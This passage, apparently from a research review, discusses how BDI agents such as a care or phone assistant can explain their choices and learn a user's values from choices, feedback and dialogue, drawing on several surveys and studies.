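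Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) report the second survey in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*. They recruited participants through university lectures, emails to students and social media, and asked them to imagine a phone assistant called SAM. In the scenario, the user usually walks or cycles home, but one day SAM buys a bus ticket without asking, and the user presses a "please explain" button.

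The longest explanation contained every kind of reason. No bicycle was available but money was (beliefs). The bus was the quickest option, and "I believe that is the most important factor for you" (a valuing). SAM had to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus (a preparatory link), and it wanted to allow the user to catch the bus (a desire). The other four explanations left some of these out. From the rankings, Winikoff and Sidorenko estimated how each element changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation:

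| Element | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| Valuing | +1,002% |
| Belief | +127% |
| Desire | +72% |
| Preparatory link | -69% |

An increase of 1,002% multiplies the odds by about 11, so adding a valuing to an explanation that had an even chance of beating another would raise its odds to about 11 to 1. The result for links is less certain because only the longest explanation contained one, and participants may have disliked its length rather than the link. But they didn't simply prefer short explanations, since their favourite combined valuings with beliefs and was longer than the explanations that had only one of these.

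The survey also measured trust, and participants' general trust in technology correlated at 0.46 with their trust in SAM (n = 74). Winikoff and Sidorenko find this encouraging because a stronger correlation would have left less room for explanations to affect trust. But the correlation doesn't show that explanations do affect trust. Participants rated whether they trusted SAM "because it can provide me a relevant explanation", so their ratings combine how much they trusted SAM with one possible reason for trusting it.

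Both surveys measured whether people liked the written explanations and found them believable, acceptable and comprehensible. Neither tested whether the explanations helped people predict what the agent would do next or correct its mistakes. An explanation could get high ratings on all of these and still mislead people about the agent.

### Why this instead of that?

The user with the frozen meal probably wants to know why she didn't get pizza, not why she got dinner at all. Winikoff extends the algorithm to such contrastive questions by removing reasons that don't help distinguish the two actions.

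Suppose Jo fetches his own staff card and then gets coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation for fetching the card has six parts: he wanted kitchen coffee, a staff card was available, he had his own, Ann was out, he preferred his own card to a colleague's, and he preferred the kitchen to the shop. If someone asks why he used his own card instead of his colleague's, the contrastive explanation includes only that he had his own card and preferred to use it. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length even as the full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

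Winikoff also ran a survey, with 104 usable responses, about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants read three scenarios for each system, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Those who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who read full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

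When participants compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it omitted that the pancake was ready to flip, which may be what participants wanted to know. Winikoff suggests letting users name the alternative they have in mind.

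The survey measured understanding only by asking participants how well they understood the system. Winikoff describes both systems as trustworthy, so more trust counted as a good result. A care robot's explanations should lower the user's trust when the robot is wrong about her, which this survey couldn't test.

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, answer contrastive questions directly from an agent's AgentSpeak plans and its log of events. In their example, a household robot orders beer online, and its owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. Their method has four steps:

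1. Find the plan that produced the order. Its context condition requires the robot to be at the fridge and no beer to be available there.
2. Find a plan that would have fetched a beer. If there are several, choose the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the first plan.
3. List the conditions that only the second plan has. Here, the robot must believe that there is beer in the fridge.
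4. Search the log backwards for the last event that made each condition false. The robot dropped its belief about the beer when it reached the fridge.

By the printed definition, the third step should also list the condition that the robot isn't already holding a beer. That condition was true, so it couldn't have prevented the robot from using the plan.

From the result, the owner can learn when the alternative became impossible and why. Davies and Esfandiari demonstrated the method on this robot, on a cleaning robot that skips a crowded dining room, and on a car that turns left to avoid traffic. The study had no human participants.

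Ex-Plan has trouble explaining why an agent chose one plan when another was also possible. If the user has both bread and a frozen dinner, no failed condition explains why the robot chose one over the other. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that the agent would have to record its reason for selecting a plan. Values matter most in these cases, and a valuing can supply that reason.

### Comparing two accounts of what happened

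About a fifth of the participants in the coffee survey wanted to follow up the explanation with a dialogue. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) describes one in which the user and the agent each have an account of what the agent perceived, believed, planned and did at each moment.

The user first asks why the agent did or didn't do something, and the agent answers with a plan. The user can then ask why the agent selected that plan, and it answers with a set of beliefs. She can also ask where each belief came from, which may be a perception or an earlier plan. The user and agent continue backwards until they find where their accounts differ.

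In one example, a Mars rover stops at a waypoint, and the user asks why it didn't move on. In both the user's account and the rover's, the rover is at the waypoint and has the goal of going further. But the user thinks the terrain was safe, while the rover had perceived shortly before that it no longer was. In another example, a robot inspects barrels when the user expected it to inspect a wall. In the user's account the wall has priority, but the robot's program gives the two inspections equal priority.

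Dennis and Oren prove that every such dialogue ends. They also prove that if the two accounts differ about an action, some dialogue can reveal the cause, which is a different perception, a missing plan or a different priority. The proofs assume that both sides reason correctly from their own accounts, but a real user may forget a fact or misapply a rule. Two software agents, one playing the human, generated many dialogues, and the researchers chose examples that made intuitive sense. They leave tests with users to future work.

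A disagreement about priority ends the dialogue. If the user expected pizza but the robot's program puts toast first, she learns that the order is not the one she expected, but not that it puts her budget before her health. An agent with valuings could add that toast is the cheapest dinner and that the agent believes cost matters most to her.

### Correcting the agent

SAM's explanation includes a statement of this kind. Suppose the user walks home for the exercise. If SAM only explains that the bus is the quickest option, she may accept this and never learn what SAM assumed about her. If it adds that speed matters most to her, she can see that her user model, the information SAM stores about her, contains a mistake. Helping users notice such mistakes is a better reason to include valuings than their popularity in surveys, but the SAM survey didn't test this benefit. Its questions covered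 whether the explanation was believable, not whether SAM was right about the participant's priorities.

The user could object to any part of the explanation, and each objection calls for a different repair:

| Explanation | Objection | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| No bicycle was available | It's in the shed | A belief about the world |
| The bus is quickest | Not at rush hour | The plan's annotation |
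| Speed matters most to you | I walk for the exercise | The user model |
| The options were walking, cycling and the bus | A colleague could drive me | The plan library |

To act on the third objection, the agent needs more than the explanation algorithm. It has to store the user's priority separately from the plans, because a priority built into the order of the file can be changed only by rewriting the program. In Jason, the stored priority could be a belief, with a plan for correcting it:

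```
most_important(speed).

+corrected(most_important(V)) : most_important(Old)
   <- -most_important(Old);
      +most_important(V);
      !reconsider(trip_home).
```

When the user corrects SAM, other software has to translate her words into a `corrected` belief. The plan then replaces the old priority with the new one and creates a goal to reconsider the trip. Dennis and Oren's dialogue doesn't include this kind of update, so finding the disagreement doesn't by itself change what the agent will do next time.

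The new priority also has no effect unless the selection function uses it and the plans are annotated with how much exercise they provide. If SAM's plans list only duration and cost, SAM can't compare the exercise from walking with that from taking the bus. It might then choose by duration and buy another ticket.

The agent also has to work out how widely the correction applies. The user may want exercise to come first every day, only in dry weather, or just this once. If SAM treats a single remark as a permanent rule, it may send her home on foot in the rain when she is already late. SAM could ask what she meant, or store the priority with the circumstances in which she stated it.

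Finally, SAM has already bought the ticket. Changing the user model affects later choices, but SAM still intends to take the bus until something makes it drop that intention. To do so, SAM would have to be open-minded in Rao and Georgeff's sense, and the last line of the Jason plan gives it a chance to reconsider. It can then abandon the bus trip, but it would need another plan to get the money back, and the bus company might not give refunds.

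## Learning values from choices and feedback

SAM's user corrected it because she had asked for an explanation and noticed a mistake. On most evenings a user asks for nothing, but she still picks one dinner over another, leaves some of it on the plate and perhaps says thank you. A robot could learn from all of this, and what it learns could belong in different parts of its program:

| What the agent learns | Example | Where it belongs |
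|---|---|---|
| Which plans work | The walking plan fails on icy evenings | Context conditions |
| How actions affect each value | A frozen meal does her health some good | Annotations on plans |
| How the user ranks the values | She puts her health above her wealth | Saliences or weights |

A robot that knew exactly which plans work could still serve toast every night, because toast hardly ever fails.

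Research on BDI agents has concentrated on plans and beliefs. The October 2025 survey by Agiollo and Omicini covers 98 works on machine learning in BDI agents and similar designs, and 81 of them deal with planning, the representation of beliefs, or both. The survey gives the number of works on representing desires as only six in its text but 15 in its table. It lists none that learn how actions affect a user's values or how the user ranks those values. The closest are models that use another agent's behaviour to infer what it wants. Such a model might infer that the user's goal is to have pizza tonight, but knowing this goal isn't enough to determine how much of her health or money she would give up for it.

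### Learning when a plan works

A programmer writes context conditions in advance and may get them wrong. In *Enhancing the Adaptation of BDI Agents Using Learning Techniques*, Airiau, Padgham and colleagues use the agent's past experience to improve these conditions. Their slides, *Incorporating Learning in BDI Agent*, describe early experiments in which each plan has a decision tree. The tree is a series of questions about the situation, such as whether it is raining and whether the shop is open, and it ends in a prediction of how often the plan succeeds.

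The test agent had 17 plans in a goal-plan tree four levels deep, and six true-or-false facts described its world. The researchers set every context condition to "true", so the agent began with no idea when any plan would work. They compared three ways of learning:

- The agent learns all the trees at the same time from all the data.
- The agent learns from the bottom up, so a plan's tree waits until the trees below it have formed.
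- The agent picks plans at random, favouring those with a higher predicted rate of success.

The bottom-up method is meant to avoid attributing a failure to the wrong plan. If the robot orders a pizza and then sends the user to fetch it on foot in a storm, dinner fails because of the walking plan. A learner that attributed the failure to the pizza plan would give up a good plan. Random selection keeps the agent trying plans that may have failed only through bad luck. It can also start after five to ten attempts, while the other two methods wait for many more.

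In *Integrating Learning into a BDI Agent for Environments with Changing Dynamics*, Singh, Sardina and colleagues add a measure of confidence that the agent uses to adjust how much it relies on what it has learned. This lets the agent learn again when conditions change. Their example is an energy management controller.

These methods help an agent predict whether a plan will succeed, but the robot needs evidence about the user to learn that she is tired of toast.

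### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward after each action and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. If the user regularly passes a cheap shop to buy from a more expensive local one, a reward that counts only money can't explain that choice.

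Learning values from choices is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. For instance, a reward that is equal for every action makes all behaviour optimal. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who always chooses option a over b and c. Any reward that ranks a highest fits these choices, whether b or c comes second. Similarly, if the user eats the frozen meal every night, the robot doesn't learn what to serve when the freezer is empty.

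Comparisons between pairs of options can fill this gap, because they also cover options that she wouldn't choose first. The usual model for them is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score u:

```
P(A preferred to B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))
```

If options A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person chooses A over B is 0.5. If A's score is one point higher, the probability is 0.73, and if it is three points higher, 0.95. A learning program adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded comparisons as closely as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

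### First the effects, then the weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use both techniques. They first use comparisons to learn how actions affect each value, which they call the value grounding. They then use inverse reinforcement learning to find how a particular person weighs the values, which they call the person's value system.

In their running example, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency (a short trip) as about sustainability (low fuel use):

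| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | -1.8 | -2.0 | -5.6 |
| Highway | -2.1 | -1.2 | -5.4 |

Suppose a driver takes the highway, although it is slower, because it saves so much fuel. An observer who knew only which route was faster and which was greener might conclude that sustainability mattered most to her. To interpret her choice correctly, the observer also needs to know how much time the highway adds and how much fuel it saves.

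The first stage therefore uses comparisons with a size. For each value, experts compare two sequences of actions and give a number y between 0 and 1 for how much better the first one serves that value. On sustainability, the city route compared with the highway gets 0.31 by the Bradley-Terry formula. A neural network then learns a score for each action. It adds up the scores along each sequence, predicts a probability p for each comparison, and reduces the average of this error:

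```
error = -( y log p + (1 - y) log(1 - p) )
```

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that a perfect fit recovers the true totals for the compared sequences, up to a constant, if a chain of comparisons links them all. The constant doesn't affect any weighted ranking.

Few people could give a preference as exact as 0.31, so the paper suggests that experts rate each sequence on a scale and the program convert the ratings with the same formula. This is easier but cruder, because two routes one step apart on the scale always get 0.73, as if they differed by one full unit. The routes in the table differ by only 0.3 on efficiency and 0.8 on sustainability.

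In the second stage, the program has the scores and looks for the weights:

1. Start with some set of weights.
2. Work out how an agent with those weights would behave, assuming that it takes better actions more often.
3. Count how often this agent would take each action in each situation.
4. Compare the counts with those of the person observed, and change the weights to reduce the difference.
5. Repeat from step 2.

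### Simulated firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise can evacuate people, contain the fire, attack it, prepare equipment or gather information. The firefighter's values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives even at great risk. In the second, drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency cross part of Shanghai's road network.

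| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the problem | 400 situations, 5 actions | 714 road segments |
| Comparisons | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Sets of weights to recover | 6 | 10 |
| Correct rankings of random pairs | 99.2% to 99.6% | 95.0% to 99.8% |

For the firefighters, the method recovered every weight to within 0.002. For the drivers, it reproduced their routes perfectly but got some of the weights wrong. One driver's actual weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the method learned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

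Roads with higher speeds also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares about time and one who cares about fuel often take the same streets. A navigation program that learns from a driver's routes can therefore conclude that she values saving fuel when she really values saving time. This mistake is harmless as long as faster roads also save fuel. If a new road were fast but wasted fuel, the program might steer her away from it because of a value she doesn't hold.

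The conditions were close to ideal. The comparisons came from the simulation's true scores, so they contained no human error, and the second stage used the agents' complete rules of behaviour instead of a sample of their trips. The agents also made their choices from weighted sums, as the method assumes people do. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tried a similar framework on real data about single decisions, but not yet on sequences of decisions by real people.

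The "true" scores also show how a program can learn an expert's mistakes. According to the paper's text, an evacuation is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but the printed formula subtracts 0.1 when the firefighter's knowledge is good. A program that learned from this formula would reproduce the error, just as a care robot would reproduce a nutritionist's mistake about salt.

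None of these experiments used a BDI agent. The simulated firefighters and drivers have situations, actions and rewards, but no plan library or intentions. A designer could try to apply the results to a BDI agent by using the learned scores as annotations on plans and the learned weights as the softgoal weights in Nunes and Luck's formula. The learning program would then need comparisons between whole plans, and the robot could still serve only the dinners that its plan library covers.

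### One pizza, two kinds of user

A small calculation shows how much a robot might conclude from a single dinner. It takes the effects of the meals from Cranefield and colleagues, while the weights and the other figures are invented for illustration. Suppose the robot knows that its user is one of two kinds of person. They weigh desire, health, wealth and sustainability differently, and the utility of a meal is the weighted sum of its effects:

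| User | Weights | Utility of frozen meal | Utility of local pizza | Chance of choosing the pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure-loving | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 48 | 45.5 | 0.44 |
| Thrifty | (1, 1, 3, 1) | 14 | -34.5 | 0.008 |

The last column uses the Bradley-Terry formula with the utilities divided by 10:

```
P(pizza) = 1 / (1 + exp((U(frozen) - U(pizza)) / 10))
```

The number 10 is called the temperature, and a higher temperature makes choices more random. The robot begins by assigning equal probability to the two types of user. It offers both meals, and the user takes the pizza. The probability that she is the pleasure-loving user is now 0.438 / (0.438 + 0.008), or about 98%. The pleasure-loving user also slightly favours the frozen meal, but she is far more likely than the thrifty user to choose the pizza.

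If she had taken the frozen meal, the robot would have learned much less, because both types of user often choose it. The probability that she was pleasure-loving would have fallen only from 50% to 36%.

The figure of 98% depends on the assumed temperature. At a temperature of 50 it would be 64%, and the robot can't tell from one dinner how random her choices are. The figure also depends on which kinds of user the robot considers. Someone who weighs health most, with weights of (1, 3, 1, 1), would choose the pizza with the same probability as the thrifty user, because the local pizza is 13 points worse than the frozen meal on both health and wealth. The robot could never tell these two users apart, however many times it offered them these two meals. The same problem arose with fuel and time in Shanghai.

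Offering a different pair of meals would let the robot tell the two users apart. Between toast and the frozen meal, the thrifty user chooses toast with a probability of 0.45 and the health-conscious user with a probability below 0.005. Varying the menu would therefore help the robot learn, though it would sometimes be offering meals to gain information rather than to benefit the user.

### A strong taste or a long wait

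The weighted sum also doesn't account for how long the user has gone without a treat. Suppose she really is thrifty. In the squared-gap model, her wealth has a salience of 3, her other values have a salience of 1, and every target is 100. She has eaten plain food for months, so her desire is down to 20 while everything else is on target. The frozen meal then scores 5,047 and the local pizza 4,809. She takes the pizza because its total is lower, and the robot becomes 98% sure that she isn't thrifty and might then spend her money on pizza every week.

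Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that agents choose according to their values and consider other factors, such as individual needs, only to break ties. They recognise this as a limitation and suggest exploring other kinds of agent.

A robot that used the squared-gap model could at least consider both explanations, but one choice wouldn't tell it which was right. If a value has salience s and is g points short of its target, then a gain of x points, up to the size of the gap, lowers the total by:

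```
s × (g² - (g - x)²)  =  s × (2gx - x²)
```

For a small gain, the x² hardly matters, and the result is roughly 2 × s × g × x. The robot can then detect only the product of salience and gap. A salience of 3 with a gap of 20 looks almost the same as a salience of 1 with a gap of 60. With larger gains the two come apart:

| Gain in desire | Salience 3, gap 20 | Salience 1, gap 60 |
|---|---|---|
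| 5 | 525 | 575 |
| 10 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 2,000 |

For the user with the high salience, the second ten points are worth only a third as much as the first ten, because they take her to her target. The user with the large unmet need still gets most of the benefit. If the robot saw how much each user would pay for a biscuit, a pizza and a restaurant meal, it could work out both their salience and their unmet need.

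The robot would need many such choices, because people are inconsistent and each treat would change the gap the robot was trying to measure. The gap also grows between meals, so the robot would have to either estimate how fast it grows or offer the user several choices at nearly the same time.

### Silence and politeness

The user's reaction after dinner could help, but it may be as ambiguous as her choice. Silence may mean she is content, tired or resigned, and a thank-you may be for the food or the effort.

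*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) measured how users' reactions can affect a program that learns from them. A small language model shopped for simulated users during the day, and each night the experiment retrained it on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. One kind of judge was a second small model that read the user's reaction but never saw the result. Its first version mistook "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" for full praise, with a confidence above 0.9.

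The second version also counted politely giving up as success. In three of its five runs, the shopping model collapsed after learning from such cases on the first night. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failed attempts among the night's lessons correlated at -0.81 with the final result, so a few wrong lessons could make that result much worse.

Kongsilp had the judge first check whether the user had given a clear verdict. If she was silent, settled for something or moved on, the model learned nothing from that attempt. Four of five runs then stayed close to those whose judge knew the true outcome, but only for two weeks. By day 60, the model had declined to the level it reached by judging itself, because it had too few examples to learn from, although they were still clean.

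A clear verdict doesn't help if the user can't see what happened. In a second test, simulated customers asked a service agent for changes they couldn't check. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Similarly, the user of a care robot can tell it whether she enjoyed a salty frozen meal, but not what the salt did to her blood pressure. Her reactions can therefore teach the robot about her enjoyment and her priorities, but it has to learn about the effects on her health from somebody who can measure them.

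Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, work with logs of real shoppers. Their system learns first from purchases and then from what users write after a recommendation. A language model sorts these replies into five types, shown here with examples for the meal robot:

| Type of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Criticism for ignoring a stated requirement | "I said no cheese" |
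| A requirement the agent could have worked out | "I can't chew that, I've just been to the dentist" |
| Plain rejection | "No, not that" |
| Comparison | "The other soup was less salty" |
| Change of topic or giving up | "Never mind. What's on television?" |

The system discards replies that reveal little about the recommendation and uses the others to work out how its previous answer should have differed. A comparison such as "less salty" is especially useful to a robot that learns values, because it shows which property of a soup mattered to the person who said it.

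Kongsilp and Zhang and colleagues handle ambiguity in much the same way, by having the system learn nothing from an unclear reaction. This protects the system from wrong lessons but can bias what it does learn. Giving up may be the strongest complaint a polite or exhausted user makes. When Zhang and colleagues' system learns from purchases, it also uses only conversations that ended in one, so a shopper who found nothing suitable has no influence at that stage. A care robot built the same way would learn most from users who complain readily. Neither system is a BDI agent, though a BDI agent could store each clear verdict as a belief about the meal.

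### Habits the user wants to break

Zhang and colleagues treat a purchase as reliable evidence that the agent has met the user's needs. This is reasonable for headphones, but people also buy things they wish they didn't. Suppose the thrifty user orders a pizza every Friday out of habit and regrets it the next day. In the earlier calculation, each pizza multiplies the odds in favour of the pleasure-loving user by about 56, so after three Fridays the odds are roughly 179,000 to 1. The robot becomes more and more certain, wrongly, that she is the pleasure-loving user. If it starts ordering the pizza for her, it makes the habit harder to break.

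The logistic rule allows for mistakes by giving even the thrifty user some chance of choosing pizza. But it treats mistakes as random, so they should be rare and cancel out over time. Mistakes caused by a habit don't cancel out, because the habit favors the same choice every week.

A better reply is to include habits among the possible explanations for the user's choices. Suppose the robot starts by assigning a 1% probability to the hypothesis that the user orders pizza on 90% of occasions whatever her values are, and splits the remaining 99% evenly between the two users from before. The probability of a habit rises to about 15% after three pizzas in a row and to 96% after ten, so the robot no longer mistakes the habit for a value.

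The robot still doesn't know what she values, because a habit of this kind is compatible with any weights. Someone who loved pizza and was glad to eat it every Friday could leave the same record. To tell the two cases apart, the robot would have to ask her what she thinks of her own behaviour.

The two-stage method offers some protection here because experts judge separately how meals affect health, so the robot doesn't conclude that pizza is healthy no matter how many she orders. It can still conclude that she doesn't care about her health, and a carer who believed that would have less reason to offer her anything other than pizza.

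### When the user's values change

A heart attack, a new grandchild or the loss of a pension can change what someone puts first, even if values are as stable as Schwartz holds. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that learning from a fixed set of data can't capture such changes, and they propose that future systems keep gathering new data.

Of the 98 works on learning BDI agents in Agiollo and Omicini's survey, 73 train the agent once, and only 25 update what it has learned while it is in use. Singh and colleagues' confidence measure comes closest to what a care robot would need, but it concerns whether plans work. With a similar measure for values, the robot might detect that the user has begun to refuse meals she used to accept, and rely less on the old weights.

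A simpler approach is to let old choices count for less. If the robot halves the weight of each choice every month, then after the pizza made it 98% sure about its user, it will be 88% sure after one month and 73% sure after two. The designer has to choose how quickly the robot forgets. A robot that forgets quickly can mistake a week of flu and plain toast for a change in the user's values. If it forgets slowly, a user who has just learned that she has diabetes keeps getting the dinners she liked last year.

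Some apparent changes in a person's values are due to context. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that a driver may put efficiency first on the highway and sustainability first in crowded streets. They suggest learning separate weights for each context, with human-readable conditions for when each set applies. In a BDI agent, such a condition could be an ordinary test on beliefs, like the one in Padgham and Singh's birthday rule.

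The squared-gap model offers another explanation. After a week of pizza, the user's desire is close to its target, so she chooses the frozen meal. She may just have had enough pizza for now and could want it again in two weeks, but a robot that learned fixed weights from her recent dinners would conclude that she now cares more about her health.

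## Learning values by asking the user

A user who used to order pizza and now picks the frozen meal may be tired of pizza, or she may have started to worry about her heart. A support agent might need to observe weeks of dinners to tell which, but she could explain in one sentence. *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) proposes that support agents learn such reasons by talking with users. In an alignment dialogue, the agent and the user try to align the agent's support with what the user needs or wants, and to keep it aligned. The agent asks most of the questions, unlike in dialogues where a user questions it about a past action.

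### What behaviour leaves out

People often want a support agent because they would like to change their behaviour, but records of behaviour show only what they have already done. For example, a record of a user ordering pizza on Fridays can't show that the user wants to stop.

Chen (2026) adds in her doctoral dissertation, *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, that people's behaviour rarely shows why they acted. Someone who ignores an app's suggestion to go for a run may be in a meeting, tired or unwilling to get wet, and each reason calls for a different change in the app's advice. Chen also argues that conversation makes the agent more transparent, because users can see from its questions what it takes into account.

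Chen acknowledges that direct questions about values, as in a questionnaire, can produce hypothetical answers that don't match what people do. A user may say that health comes first because it sounds like the right answer. Chen's approach is to ask about a particular event, so that the user has a real choice to explain. This probably helps, but people also make excuses for real choices, so the robot should treat a stated value as evidence, much as it treats a purchase.

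A user who answers truthfully may still have conflicting desires, such as wanting to eat better in the long run and wanting pizza tonight. Chen, Tielman and colleagues describe choosing between the present wish and the long-term need as a moral challenge for the agent. They don't resolve it, but they hope the dialogue can help the agent find the most suitable support.

### One dialogue, step by step

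Suppose the robot has ordered a pizza from the local shop. The evening is dry, so the robot suggests that the user walk there to collect it, but she stays in her chair.

1. The robot notices that she hasn't followed its advice. It doesn't yet know whether its reasoning was faulty, its user model was wrong from the start, or something has changed, such as her mood or her goals.
2. It asks what kept her from walking today.
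3. She answers that her knee hurts, and that she doesn't like being out after dark anyway. The robot extracts two reasons, a pain that may pass and a lasting dislike that applies only in the evening.
4. It updates the user model with a belief about her knee, marked with today's date, and a preference that depends on the time of day.
5. It chooses differently. Tonight it has the pizza delivered, if its library contains a plan for that. Once her knee is better, it suggests a walk in the afternoon.

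Neither of her reasons for refusing the walk shows how much she values her health. A robot that learned only from behaviour might have taken the refusal as evidence that she cares little about it.

Reasons of this sort are common. Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025), in *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, sorted the explanations people gave for not keeping to their own health goals. They were looking for values, social circumstances and features of the situation, and found seven further kinds of reason. The examples below are invented for the meal robot, as are the suggestions for where a BDI agent could store each one:

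| Kind of reason | Example | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Individual challenge | "My knee hurts" | A belief that context conditions test |
| Environmental or societal challenge | "There's no bus on Sundays" | A belief that context conditions test |
| Priority or preference | "I'd rather have something warm" | A preference rule |
| Norm or obligation | "I promised to eat with my sister" | A norm |
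| Belief | "Frozen food has no vitamins" | A belief about the user's opinion |
| Tangible outcome | "Pizza keeps me awake" | An annotation on a plan |
| Emotional outcome | "Eating alone makes me sad" | An annotation on a plan |

The robot could easily make the mistake of recording the remark about vitamins as a fact about food, and it would then start to rate frozen meals as unhealthy. It should record only that she believes this, which may be a reason to talk to her about it.

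### How people take the questions

Chen, Tielman and colleagues first tried out the idea by showing written dialogues to 13 adults, with an average age of 26, in two online focus groups. The dialogues covered six situations in which a man called John departed from his goals, for example because of bad weather or a birthday party. In some versions the agent accepted his first reason, and in others it asked about the values behind that reason.

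Most participants disliked the deeper questions, even when they understood their purpose. When the agent mentioned John's values, some found it sarcastic or passive-aggressive and said they would feel judged, even when the comment was only meant to acknowledge what mattered to him. Participants preferred an agent that suggested an alternative to one that simply accepted his decision.

The group was small and young, and its members were reading somebody else's conversation. They may also have objected to the wording more than to the topic. Chen and colleagues followed this up in an online experiment with 234 people, 83% of them under 35. Each participant named a health goal and three situations in which it would be hard to keep to it. A rule-based chatbot then discussed one of these situations, chosen at random, in one of three ways:

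- Four open questions, which asked what influenced the choice, why that was important, what feeling it gave and why.
- Three open questions on set topics, namely the social side of the situation, its other features and the participant's values.
- The same three topics with lists of answers to choose from.

| Average rating | Open "why" questions | Open questions on set topics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
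| Experience of the dialogue (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Completeness of the reasons (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Accuracy of the reasons (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Guilt (1–5) | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.74 |
| Pride in achievement (1–5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |

Participants gave significantly less complete reasons with multiple choice than with open questions on set topics. The "why" questions produced a significantly worse experience and less pride. The type of dialogue had no significant effect on guilt or shame, which depended on how prone participants were to shame in general. So the experiment only partly supports the focus groups' complaint.

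Ratings also varied with education. Participants who had only finished high school rated multiple choice highest (4.55) and open questions on set topics lowest (4.25). Those with a degree rated open questions on set topics highest (4.42) and "why" questions lowest (4.02). Chen suggests offering a list of answers along with a space for the user's own words, so that each user can choose whichever is easier.

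The experiment also shows that people seldom talk about values. When the chatbot asked which personal values had contributed to the choice, 51% of the answers contained new information, and 30% of those, or about 15% of all answers, expressed a value. The question "Why is it important to you?", which doesn't use the word "values", did almost as well, at about 14%. These figures leave out values that participants had already mentioned, but a robot that asked either question once would still usually learn no new value.

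### From an answer to a knowledge graph

Chen and seven collaborators built a prototype for people with type 2 diabetes. A rule-based program runs the dialogue, and a second component turns each answer into a fact with a subject, a relation and an object. For example, "I love walking" becomes "Pedro – like – walking". The system stores these facts in a knowledge graph, as links between people, activities, values and circumstances. Another graph contains medical knowledge about diabetes.

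A reasoning engine uses both graphs. It compares the user's health data with the medical knowledge to decide what type of help is suitable, such as more exercise. It then picks an activity of that type that fits the user's preferences, values and situation, perhaps a walk with family instead of a visit to the gym. The design also allows it to ask for more information or to withhold advice until it knows more. The team demonstrated the prototype in 2024 but left its evaluation to future work, so there is no evidence yet that its advice improves after a conversation.

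Parts of this design would fit a BDI agent quite easily. In Jason, a programmer could write the fact that Pedro likes walking as the belief `likes(pedro, walking)`. The reasoning engine's two stages also resemble plan selection. The engine uses medical knowledge to narrow the options, much as a BDI agent uses context conditions, and then chooses among them using the user's preferences.

But the prototype has no plan library in the BDI sense. It recommends an activity and leaves the rest to the user, whereas a care robot needs plans with actions and sub-goals, and has to recover when one fails. The stored facts would also have to influence the robot's choice. A fact such as "likes walking" contains no number, so it could support a preference rule but couldn't supply a salience for Cranefield and colleagues' formula unless someone decided how many points a liking is worth.

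Reducing an answer to a short fact can also lose part of its meaning. In another experiment in the dissertation, people read about a user's reasons for missing a goal as a full dialogue, a structured list or an interactive chart. They answered factual questions most accurately after reading the dialogue and more quickly with the list. For questions that required further reasoning, no format was consistently best. Most participants were not professional coaches, and a program doesn't read as people do, but the robot should probably keep the user's own words alongside whatever it extracts from them.

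Five healthcare experts told Chen that summaries of such dialogues could make diabetes appointments more useful, but they worried about privacy and overly scripted conversations. They were also sceptical about letting the agent recommend medical strategies.

### Letting a language model interpret the conversation

A language model can use a person's full answer without first breaking it into separate facts. The Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment system (2024) uses a language model to find out what a person means by a value such as respect. The model shows her examples of an agent's behaviour, asks her to judge them and follows up on her reasons. A second model then uses the conversation to judge new behaviour as she would. In two studies with 30 participants in total, people varied in how they defined respect and ethical choices by self-driving cars. Blair, Larson and Law continued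 this work in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). They report that the reflective dialogue made the judgements 9% to 12% more accurate than those of similar models without it.

This approach suits values that are hard to define in advance. If the user says that a good dinner is one that "doesn't make a fuss", no value in the meal tree covers that, but a language model may be able to apply it to a new dish. The drawback is that a BDI agent gets a conversation instead of a weight or a rule. The robot would have to call the model whenever it compared plans, and the user couldn't check what it had understood by inspecting a ranking. Chen also warns that language models can behave inconsistently when prompts differ slightly in wording.

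### When a question is worth asking

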